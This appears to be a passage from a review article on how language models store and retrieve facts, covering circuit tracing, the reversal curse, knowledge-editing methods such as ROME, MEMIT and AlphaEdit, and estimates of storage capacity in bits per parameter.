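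Hernandez and colleagues also tested addition, and found that adding a fixed vector to the subject's hidden state approximated the model much less well than their full formula did. One difficulty is that hidden states also encode information unrelated to meaning, such as a word's spelling. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) argues that the arithmetic works only within the part of the hidden state that represents meaning.

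### From Dallas to Austin

A model's use of a concept is easier to see when a question needs two facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital.

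To find out, the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers. It had 30 million features, which are units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to something a person can name. They then traced which features influenced which others on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activated a group of features that promotes the names of capitals in general. The two paths met in features that promote "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

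The researchers tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the group of features that promotes capitals made it produce words that weren't capitals, while the Texas features stayed largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

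In this example, the model represents "capital" separately from any state and uses the same mechanism for Texas and California. It still needs a stored link between California and Sacramento, which the concept of a capital doesn't include. The researchers sometimes had to activate the features more strongly when they inserted places that weren't US states, so the mechanism may not work equally well for all places.

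The same study found concepts that don't depend on language. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. Shared features were most common in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were more specific to each language.

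Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to publish successes. The Dallas example shows that a model can combine a concept with separate facts in this way, but not how often models do so.

### Facts that work in one direction

If a model stored a fact as a link between two things, it should be able to follow the link from either end. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that it often can't. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts always gave the name first, and another 30 always gave the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third group appeared in both orders, so the model could learn that such facts are reversible.

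The largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time for facts it had seen in training with the description first, and the right description 50% of the time for facts it had seen with the name first. When the questions were reversed, accuracy fell to 0.1% and 0% respectively. For the facts seen with the name first, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models, more data and different training settings didn't help. A model can easily reverse a statement that is in its prompt, so the failure lies in what training stores.

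Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they asked it to name each parent's child, it succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. This test is less conclusive than the test with invented facts because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid some questions about private individuals.

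The training method may explain the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that training a left-to-right model on "A is B" teaches it to predict B from A, but never A from B. A simple associative memory has the same asymmetry, because retrieving France from Paris requires a different outer product, France·Parisᵀ, from the one that retrieves Paris from France.

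The reversal curse probably doesn't affect well-known facts, because ordinary text states them in both orders. Rare facts may appear in only one order, so the curse persists even with trillions of tokens of training text, according to Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They propose training on every passage twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that adding a special kind of training example can also overcome the curse in left-to-right models.

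A model may answer in both directions without having formed a single two-way concept. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models trained to fill in hidden words, a method that reduces the reversal curse. The models succeeded only when training made them predict the first entity as well as the second. Evidence from inside the models suggested that they stored the forward and reverse versions of a fact separately.

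### Words that merely occur together

A model may also complete "The capital city of France is" with "Paris" just because the words "capital", "France" and "Paris" often occur together. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) tested for this in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* by comparing the probability of the right answer after "is" with its probability after "is not". A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France should give "Paris" a much lower probability after "is not".

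They invented 20 countries, each with a capital, and gave each capital an animal it was famous for. They then wrote two sets of training texts, one that stated every fact directly in ten different wordings and one that only implied the facts. With real names substituted for the invented ones, a passage from the second set might state that London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and then that the capital of France is coloured green. The colours changed from passage to passage, so a model could predict them consistently only by learning which city was the capital.

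Models trained on direct statements gave the right city almost the same probability after "is not" as after "is". They answered simple questions perfectly but did poorly on questions that required them to use the fact in another way. LLaMA 3 8B scored as follows:

| Test | Trained on direct statements | Trained on indirect passages |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
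| Question in reverse | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Question needing common sense | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Question combining two facts | 38.8% | 92.5% |

Word order may partly explain the high score on reversed questions, because the city comes before the country in passages like the one about colours.

Zhang and colleagues then reset parts of the fine-tuned models to their earlier weights, layer by layer. After training on direct statements, the ability to answer simple questions depended mostly on changes in the middle layers. The ability to answer multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third of the layers, whichever training texts the researchers had used. They conclude that models store co-occurrence and real association in largely separate places. However, they fine-tuned the models on a handful of facts, and a common fact appears in far more varied settings in pretraining data.

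### Retrieving a capital after one phrasing but not another

The form of a question can matter as much as its direction. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, October 2026) separated learning a fact from learning to produce it on request, which ordinary training mixes together. The experiments mainly used Pythia-410M, a small open model, and made-up capital cities.

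In the first stage, one copy of the model was trained on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy was trained on the same facts in five forms, including a question, an instruction and the short form "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, both copies were trained identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements, so any later difference in how they retrieved the new facts had to come from the first stage.

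| Request | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both copies had evidently learned the new facts, but the first could hardly produce them unless the request ended like its training sentences. Training the first copy four times as long in the second stage didn't help with the list form, which begins with a dash. The second copy had learned a way of answering that carried over to facts it had never seen in that form. This transfer was fairly narrow. The list form differs from one of the trained forms only by the dash, and the two requests that shared no pair of adjacent tokens with the earlier training improved little.

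Jang and colleagues traced the difference to the hidden state just before the answer. In the copy trained only on statements, replacing this state during a list request with the state from the usual statement raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. The replacement worked almost as well when it came from a sentence about a different country (95.1%) or about a currency (94.6%). The reverse replacement lowered accuracy on the usual statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. The state therefore carries something general, closer to a signal to produce the stored answer than to the answer itself.

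In another experiment they kept the training sentences the same but altered this state during training, moving it towards the state that a different form produces. With no intervention after training, accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3% instead of 2.4%. The effects also appeared in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, though Qwen could answer 60.3% of list requests without help. Large chatbots have been trained on many more forms of question and may have much less trouble, but a failure to answer is still poor evidence that a fact is missing from the weights.

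### Learning by rote first

Despite these failures, a model can memorise a fact without a meaningful setting and learn its meaning later, as Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) found in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They invented 100 pairs for each of five relations, including mothers, authors and capitals. In the first phase, Qwen2.5-1.5B memorised lines such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] stands for a meaningless token, a different one for each relation. After 20 passes through the data, the model answered ordinary questions about the pairs correctly 36% of the time.

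In the second phase, the researchers trained the model once on 50 of the pairs for each relation, written in a single ordinary wording such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Accuracy rose to 76%. For the pairs left out of this phase, the average probability of the right answer rose from 0.18 to 0.79 when the question used the training wording. The model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, although all the training was in English.

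More thorough memorising led to better generalising. In a test with 100 authors, accuracy on new wordings after the second phase was 35% with three passes of rote learning and 98% with ten. If the model had memorised the pairs well, a single pair in one wording, repeated eight times, was enough for about 75% accuracy. A model that memorised the pairs without the meaningless token couldn't generalise. The hidden states for each relation had already begun to form separate clusters during rote learning, and the second phase appears to have given each cluster a meaning.

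The experiment shows that a model can attach a list learned by rote to a concept it already has. It doesn't show that the model built the concept of a mother from 100 memorised pairs, because Qwen had learned what a mother is during pretraining, and its ability to answer in German depended on that. The attachment also doesn't depend on whether the memorised claims are true. When the researchers trained a model to say that 50 of the mothers were abusing their children, it extended the accusation to the other 50.

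Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, trained very small transformers from scratch to avoid the influence of earlier knowledge. Their data had no real words. Each of 100 facts was an arbitrary pair of tokens placed in a sequence of filler tokens. The filler followed one of ten templates, which could differ in their statistical patterns and in the positions of the two fact tokens. The researchers varied how many templates each fact appeared in, from one to nine, while keeping the number of appearances roughly constant. They then tested whether a model could complete a fact in a template where it had never seen that fact.

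All the models eventually recalled the facts in familiar templates. Models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates often failed in new ones, even after longer training. The exception was data in which the fact tokens always stood in the same positions, where low variety caused at most a delay. Models trained on highly varied data took longer to learn the facts at all. After 3,000 training steps a medium level of variety worked best, but by 16,000 steps the models with the most varied data had caught up.

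The small models had enough capacity to generalise at every level of variety, so the problem was that repetitive training data didn't lead them to the general solution. This agrees with what Jang and colleagues saw in a pretrained model, and helps explain why a fact repeated in one form can be perfectly memorised but nearly useless.

### Are facts and concepts rivals?

These results show some competition, mostly between a narrow and a general way of storing the same fact. Zhang and colleagues found that models learn co-occurrence quickly and that this interferes with learning the relation. Resetting some of the weights during training, so that the model lost the co-occurrence it had learned, improved its later performance on reasoning questions, while the facts to be learned stayed the same.

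In other cases a memorised item becomes part of a general ability. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers partly with a memorised table of one-digit sums. One entry, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where the model had to work out a year from a journal's volume number. Removing that entry because it is memorised would damage a skill the model also uses outside arithmetic exercises.

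Wu and colleagues conclude that memorising and generalising are complementary. That is reasonable as an account of how models learn, since a general pattern has to come from examples, and both their results and those of Behnia and colleagues show memorised pairs becoming usable in new settings. It is less clear that a model must keep the examples afterwards. When Jang and colleagues used only wrong capitals in the first stage, average accuracy for the new facts on the list form and "The capital of X:" still rose from 1.2% to 68.1%. Using currencies instead raised it to 94.4%. The model evidently learned something in the first stage that did not depend on the particular answers, which is encouraging for efforts to keep concepts and discard facts.

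The experiments on linear maps give a reason for caution, because they found the clearest general operation for "capital of" in models that had already stored a great many capitals, and the operation worked by selecting from that stored information. A model that had never stored Paris with France would have to use its concept of a capital differently, such as to form a search query or recognise the answer in a document.

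## What editing single facts shows about where they are stored

Causal tracing suggested that the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject, are important for recalling facts. If those layers store a fact, a suitable change to their weights should change that fact and leave others alone. This idea led to many methods of knowledge editing, which changes one stored fact by altering weights without retraining the model. Editing can test claims about where facts are stored, and a reliable method would also weaken the complaint that facts in weights are hard to update.

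### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Meng and colleagues built a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test what their tracing had suggested. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and a researcher wants it to answer "Rome". ROME takes four steps:

1. **Choose a layer.** The researchers pick one MLP layer from the range where tracing found the largest average effect. In GPT-J the usual choice is layer 6. ROME changes only the second of the layer's two matrices, W.
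2. **Compute the key.** The key, k\*, is the vector that enters W at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". It varies with the words before the name, so ROME averages it over 50 short random texts that end with the name.
3. **Solve for the value.** ROME looks for a vector, v\*, that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the MLP layer's output at that token. Gradient descent adjusts the vector until "Rome" becomes likely. A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. No weights change in this step.
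4. **Write the update.** ROME replaces W with a new matrix that returns v\* for the key k\*.

The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The term v\* − Wk\* is the difference between what the layer should return for the Eiffel Tower and what it returns now. C summarises the keys that the layer receives in ordinary text, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia. The update is called "rank-one" because it is a single outer product. Of all the matrices that return v\* for k\*, the updated matrix has the smallest total squared error on the keys already in the memory.

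An example with a two-dimensional memory shows what C contributes. Let the Eiffel Tower's key be (1, 0) and the Louvre's (0.6, 0.8), and let the output for Paris be (1, 0) and for Rome (0, 1). A matrix with the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0) returns Paris for both keys. To return Rome for the tower, the matrix's output must change by (−1, 1). If the update multiplied this change by the tower's own key, the Louvre's output would also change, to 0.4 for Paris and 0.6 for Rome.

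With C computed from these two keys, ROME multiplies the change by (1, −0.75) instead. The dot product of this vector with the tower's key is 1, and with the Louvre's key it is 0, so the edit moves the tower to Rome without affecting the Louvre. It may still affect other landmarks. If a landmark had the key (0.8, 0.6), which was not used to compute C, its score for Paris would drop from 1.1 to 0.75 and its score for Rome would rise from 0 to 0.35. The model would still place it in Paris, but by a smaller margin.

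### Three tests of an edit

Researchers usually check whether the model gives the new answer (efficacy), whether it still does so when they reword the question (generalisation), and whether its answers about other facts stay the same (specificity). In this example, the model should also answer "Rome" when someone asks where to find the tower, and should still say that the Louvre is in Paris.

Meng and colleagues assembled a set of 21,919 false statements, called CounterFact, for these tests. An edit passes the efficacy and generalisation tests if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. It passes the specificity test if the old answer still ranks above the new one for similar subjects for which the old answer is true. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% on efficacy, 96.4% on generalisation and 75.4% on specificity, where the unedited model scored 78.1%. An editing method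 based on knowledge neurons scored 28.7% on efficacy.

The generated text also changed in plausible ways. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with a fellow physician, Joseph Lister. It continued to describe the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer. An important restriction is that ROME changes a fact in one direction only, so changing the answer to a question about famous landmarks in Rome would need a separate edit.

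### Writing thousands of facts at once

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to edit thousands at once with a method called MEMIT. For each new fact, MEMIT computes the hidden state that the subject's last token should have at the end of a range of important MLP layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It then divides the change among these layers. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of it, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Changing one layer alters the input to the next, so MEMIT recomputes the hidden states after each step.

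Within a layer, MEMIT writes all the facts together:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys for the new facts, and R contains the difference between the desired and current output for each one. C₀ serves the same purpose as C in ROME, but is multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly the method protects old facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that both methods have the same goal, but ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly while MEMIT only minimises the error. This looser requirement makes it possible to solve for many facts at once.

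The following CounterFact scores, in per cent, are for GPT-J. The baseline comes from the MEMIT tests.

| Edits to GPT-J | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| One, by fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| One, by ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| 10,000, by ROME in sequence | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| 10,000, by MEMIT together | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

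After 10,000 edits, ROME's scores were 50%, which is chance level on a test that compares only two answers. MEMIT also worked on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, with 97.2% efficacy. Some relations were harder to edit than others, and every method did poorly at editing facts about which sport an athlete plays.

### Tracing is a poor guide to where editing works

ROME's success seemed to confirm the tracing results, since edits worked best on average at the last subject token and in the middle layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this match holds for individual facts. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, they measured how strongly tracing pointed to each layer, then used ROME to overwrite the fact at several layers. If a fact is stored where tracing places it, an edit should work better there than at other layers.

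The tracing result did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, its correlation with the edit's success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last, although tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

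Scores were so close to the maximum that tracing had little variation left to explain. This can't be the whole reason, because Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and other measures of success. They also tried different tasks, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. The tracing result helped most in that last task, which closely resembles tracing, but it still explained only about 3% more of the variation.

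Tracing measures where hidden states carry information about a fact during recall, whereas editing tests where changing the weights can alter the answer, so these findings don't show that tracing is wrong. Every layer adds to the same hidden state, so a large enough addition at one layer may override what several others contribute. Hase and colleagues hypothesise that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still credit tracing with showing that the subject's last token is important.

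A successful edit is weak evidence about where the original fact was stored. If a change to layer 6 makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it doesn't follow that layer 6 stored the link to Paris. Hochman and colleagues later found that most facts have more than one route through the network, which is consistent with this.

The old fact may even remain in the model after the edit. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, edited a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The edits could make it produce the right next token, but the reasoning that followed often returned to the outdated fact. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) makes the related criticism that the standard tests examine only the text a model produces, so they can't establish whether the new fact has replaced the old one inside the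 model.

### Consequences that do not follow

If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy, and the Seine no longer flows past it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such further changes ripple effects. They built a set of 5,000 edits with questions about what should change and what should not. Applied to the Eiffel Tower, their criteria would require the following:

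- The model draws logical conclusions, such as that the tower is in Italy.
- It combines the edit with facts about the new city, so that the mayor of the tower's city is the mayor of Rome.
- It combines the edit with facts that lead to the tower, such as which engineer's company built it.
- It applies the edit to other names, including "La Tour Eiffel".
- It leaves the tower's other properties, such as its height, unchanged.

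A sixth criterion covers relations with several correct answers. If an edit gives the singer Prince an extra sibling, the model should still name Tyka Nelson as his sister.

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models and found that the edited models often failed to change related facts to match. Larger models did better. Edits to subjects that appear often in training text caused more logical errors. Simply putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results but still left much room for improvement. Three years later, *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) still found a large gap between how well methods changed a fact and how well the edited models handled related facts.

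These failures are unsurprising given how ROME works. It changes what one layer returns for the Eiffel Tower's key. A question about the sights of Paris uses a different key, so the stored list of sights may still include the tower. If the new fact is in the prompt instead, the model can combine it with other facts as it works out the answer.

### Damage from successive edits

Keeping a model's facts current would require repeated edits. In the MEMIT experiments, ROME worked for ten successive edits to GPT-J but began to deteriorate by 32. In a test with real facts, 10,000 edits reduced the model's accuracy on unrelated questions from 27.0% to 0.9%.

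MEMIT also does worse when it writes facts one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested up to 2,000 edits to GPT-J and found that the model's answers about neighbouring facts became steadily less accurate. MEMIT forgot just over a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME did. The third landmark in the worked example suggests why damage builds up. Each edit slightly changes the output for any key that overlaps with the edited one, and thousands of these small changes can reverse an answer.

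Ren and colleagues propose a further explanation. A model's hidden states vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a change that would be negligible in a high-variation direction can swamp the normal signal in a low-variation one. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that even one edit could cause changes larger than the normal signal in many directions. Edits made with ROME and MEMIT tended to be less reliable when the distortions were larger, but there was no clear pattern for AlphaEdit, a newer method. The researchers describe their explanation as a hypothesis that further experiments could refute.

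### Keeping edits out of the way

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this damage by confining each edit to directions that existing facts don't use. In the worked example, the Louvre stayed in Paris because the update was perpendicular to its key. AlphaEdit enforces the same condition for a large sample of keys, K₀, taken from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. It multiplies the update by a projection matrix P for which PK₀ = 0, so that

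(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

AlphaEdit projects the update Δ onto directions that the sampled keys don't use, called the null space, so the layer's output for those keys stays the same whatever Δ is. In practice this protection is approximate, because hardly any direction is completely unused, and AlphaEdit also counts directions that the sampled keys use very little as unused. The method also penalises changes to the output for keys from earlier edits.

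After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, made in batches, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on efficacy and MEMIT scored 65.7%. On specificity, AlphaEdit scored 67.9% and MEMIT 51.6%, compared with 89.5% for the unedited model, so protecting the sampled keys did not protect all the neighbouring facts.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores as the original paper, but found limits when they went beyond its tests. After 5,000 edits, efficacy had fallen to about 49% on Llama 3 8B and to similar levels on three other models. By 10,000 edits, efficacy on GPT-J had recovered to 97.8%, which they could not explain, but Llama 3 8B had lost most of its ability on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on small Phi-3 and Gemma-2 models, probably because their layers are built differently. The edited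 models also tended to write incoherent text, though a fault in the published software may be part of the cause.

Other recent work reports stable results over longer sequences. *HiEdit* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose which layers to edit for each fact, and gives examples of early and recent edits that survive after 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) attributes the stability of some methods to a normalisation step, which can allow early edits to make later ones easier. Performance collapses at once without it.

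*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) goes furthest in answering the objection about successive edits. It describes a method that makes edits one after another, produces exactly the same weights as making them all together, and allows tens of thousands of edits. This equivalence requires the keys and the desired changes to stay fixed throughout, which is possible if the developer computes both from a saved copy of the original weights. It may not hold for methods that edit several layers, such as MEMIT. The result suggests that a long sequence of edits need not cause extra damage, but the edited model still has any weaknesses that come from editing the facts together, including failures to update other facts that follow from the edited ones.

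### Tests closer to ordinary use

Many of the high scores depended on lenient tests. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used six methods to correct models' wrong answers to questions, starting from a fresh copy of the model for each edit. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the edited models answered 38.5% of the questions correctly, whereas earlier work had reported success rates of about 96%.

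Two practices caused most of the difference. Earlier tests gave the model the correct preceding words of the answer as it produced each new one, so one mistake could not lead to another. They also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. Without the cut, a model might name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen correctly and then keep repeating his name or add something false. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, letting the output run until it ended on its own lowered ROME's success rate from 95.4% to 47.8%. After 1,000 successive edits, five of the six methods were nearly useless, with an average success rate of 9.3%. The sixth, a form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5%.

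Ren and colleagues also let models write their answers freely, and compared weight editing with SCR, a method that stores new facts as text and puts the relevant ones in the prompt. They obtained these scores, in per cent, after successive edits to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B:

| Method | New fact | Reworded question | Unrelated facts | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
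| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

AlphaEdit did better on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 69.5% on new facts and 55.5% on reworded questions, but SCR outperformed every weight-editing method there too. AlphaEdit's one clear strength in these tests was that it left the reasoning model almost as good at mathematics after 100 edits as before, while ROME reduced the model's accuracy nearly to zero.

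Editing can damage a model without lowering its score on general tests. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 successive edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then examined facts he had not edited. He measured how strongly the model preferred its remembered answer to a different one in a retrieved passage. With a cautious form of fine-tuning, the model's MMLU score did not change, but its preferences varied 36% less from fact to fact, so it distinguished less between cases. The error rate among the quarter of choices it was most confident about rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

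### How hard are facts in weights to maintain?

The evidence supports the complaint that stored facts are hard to maintain, especially when a model needs continual updates rather than an occasional correction. A developer can often change the answer to one question with little visible harm. But keeping a model current means making many such changes, updating whatever follows from them and checking that nothing else has changed. No method in these tests does all of this reliably. The newer methods may prevent damage from accumulating, but they need tests in which models answer freely and have to use the edited facts.

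Editing is only one way to update weights, and its failures don't show that further training on varied text would fail in the same way. Retraining takes more compute, however, which is why researchers turned to editing. Unlike retrieval, which needs a search or a longer prompt, weight editing also adds no time to each query. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, recommend using external memory first and making only small edits to weights. Anand's results suggest caution even about that combination, since a model that has been edited many times may be worse at judging the documents it retrieves.

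## How much model capacity facts take up

The difficulty of maintaining facts would matter less if they took up little of a model's capacity. Researchers measure this capacity in bits. Specifying one of D equally likely items takes log₂ D bits, so a birthday drawn at random from 365 days takes about 8.5 bits.

### Counting bits with invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people so that they would know exactly how much there was to learn. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and a program turned these into short biographies with varied wording. Specifying one of the 67,200 possible birth dates takes 16 bits, and specifying one of the 300 universities takes about 8. All five facts and a choice of pronoun came to 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

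The researchers trained models from scratch on the biographies and checked what probability each model gave to the correct values. Leaving out the names, which the full measure also counts, the calculation is

bits stored = N × (47.6 − L)

Here N is the number of people and L is the model's average penalty, in bits, over all of one person's values. L is 0 for a model that has learned every value and 47.6 for one that has stored nothing and guesses at random. L counts only the tokens that carry facts, so predicting stock phrases such as "mentorship and guidance" does not lower it.

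When each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures per fact, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. The wording can vary between exposures, and Allen-Zhu and Li think that one pass through Wikipedia might include 1,000 exposures to the capital of the United States. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together.

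The shape of the network had little effect on capacity. After 1,000 exposures, even models without any MLP layers stored about as much per parameter as models with them, which fits the earlier evidence that attention layers store facts. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it by more than half.

Stored bits are useful only if the model can retrieve them. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and then tested them on the other half. The models could use most of what they had stored. When each biography had only one wording, the models stored almost as many bits but could answer hardly any questions with them.

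### Why another estimate is nearly twice as high

*How much can language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates model capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The researchers trained models on random sequences of tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the researchers added data, the amount stored levelled off, and they took that level as the model's capacity. Storing weights at 32 bits instead of 16 raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

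The higher figure, from random sequences, is closer to a model's total memory, and the lower one, from biographies, is a better guide to how many facts it can hold. A model trained on random sequences has only those sequences to memorise, and every token counts towards the figure. A model trained on biographies must also learn to produce English sentences, which takes up parameters but isn't counted, and it must tie each value to a name.

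Neither figure holds for every setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues but had small transformers memorise random labels, and measured only 0.78 bits per parameter.

### The smallest transformer that holds N facts

In October 2026 a study seemed to show that transformers can do far better. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorise N random knowledge triples without error. Every entity and relation was one token, so the model received "France" and "capital" and had to rank "Paris" first. The researchers tuned the training settings carefully and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact.

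For datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the width the model needed (the length of its hidden state) closely followed a logarithm:

width ≈ 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

Storing a thousand times more facts required only about six times the width, which rose from roughly 3 to 19. Basareh and colleagues suggest that language models may therefore be able to store much more knowledge than earlier work indicated.

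That conclusion depends on which parameters one counts. The largest dataset contains about 700,000 bits, while the transformer layer at that size has 4,617 parameters, which could hold fewer than 150,000 bits even at 32 bits each. Most of the information must be in the embedding table, which holds one vector for each entity and relation and makes up 99% of the parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted all the parameters, they got between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest datasets.

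A further experiment supports this reading. The researchers kept the number of facts at 9,216 but replaced 9,216 entities and one relation with 96 entities and 96 relations. This made the embedding table's vocabulary 48 times smaller, so the layer had to grow, and the width the model needed rose from 6 to 45. Their formulas give about 2.2 bits per parameter before the change and 1.8 after.

The study also found that models needed less width to memorise facts when some followed from others. In a symmetric relation, such as being siblings, half of the triples follow from the other half. The reduction appeared only with thorough tuning. When the researchers adjusted only the learning rate and batch size, symmetric facts needed the same width as random ones.

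### What 195 capitals cost

Suppose a model has to learn the capitals of 195 countries, and each could be any of 10,000 cities. Storing one capital takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, so storing all of them takes about 2,600 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the capitals would need about 1,300 parameters. That is little more than a millionth of the weights in a model with a billion parameters, the size that Karpathy imagines for a cognitive core.

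The calculation leaves out several things:

- Real capitals are easier to guess than random cities, so they should need fewer bits.
- With 100 exposures instead of 1,000, the same facts would need about 2,600 parameters.
- The figure of 2 bits is an average for a whole model filled close to its limit. Nobody could point to the 1,300 parameters that hold the capitals.
- The model must already know the names of the cities. If each name consists of two tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the formula of Allen-Zhu and Li gives about 180,000 bits for the list, roughly 70 times as much as the links to countries.

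A model needs the names anyway to read about those cities, and even with them the total is less than a hundredth of one per cent of the capacity of a billion-parameter model. Paris is therefore a poor example of wasted capacity. If facts do take up much capacity, most of it must go to the long tail of obscure ones. Each of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people takes about 50 bits, including the name, so 40 million of them would fill the same model.

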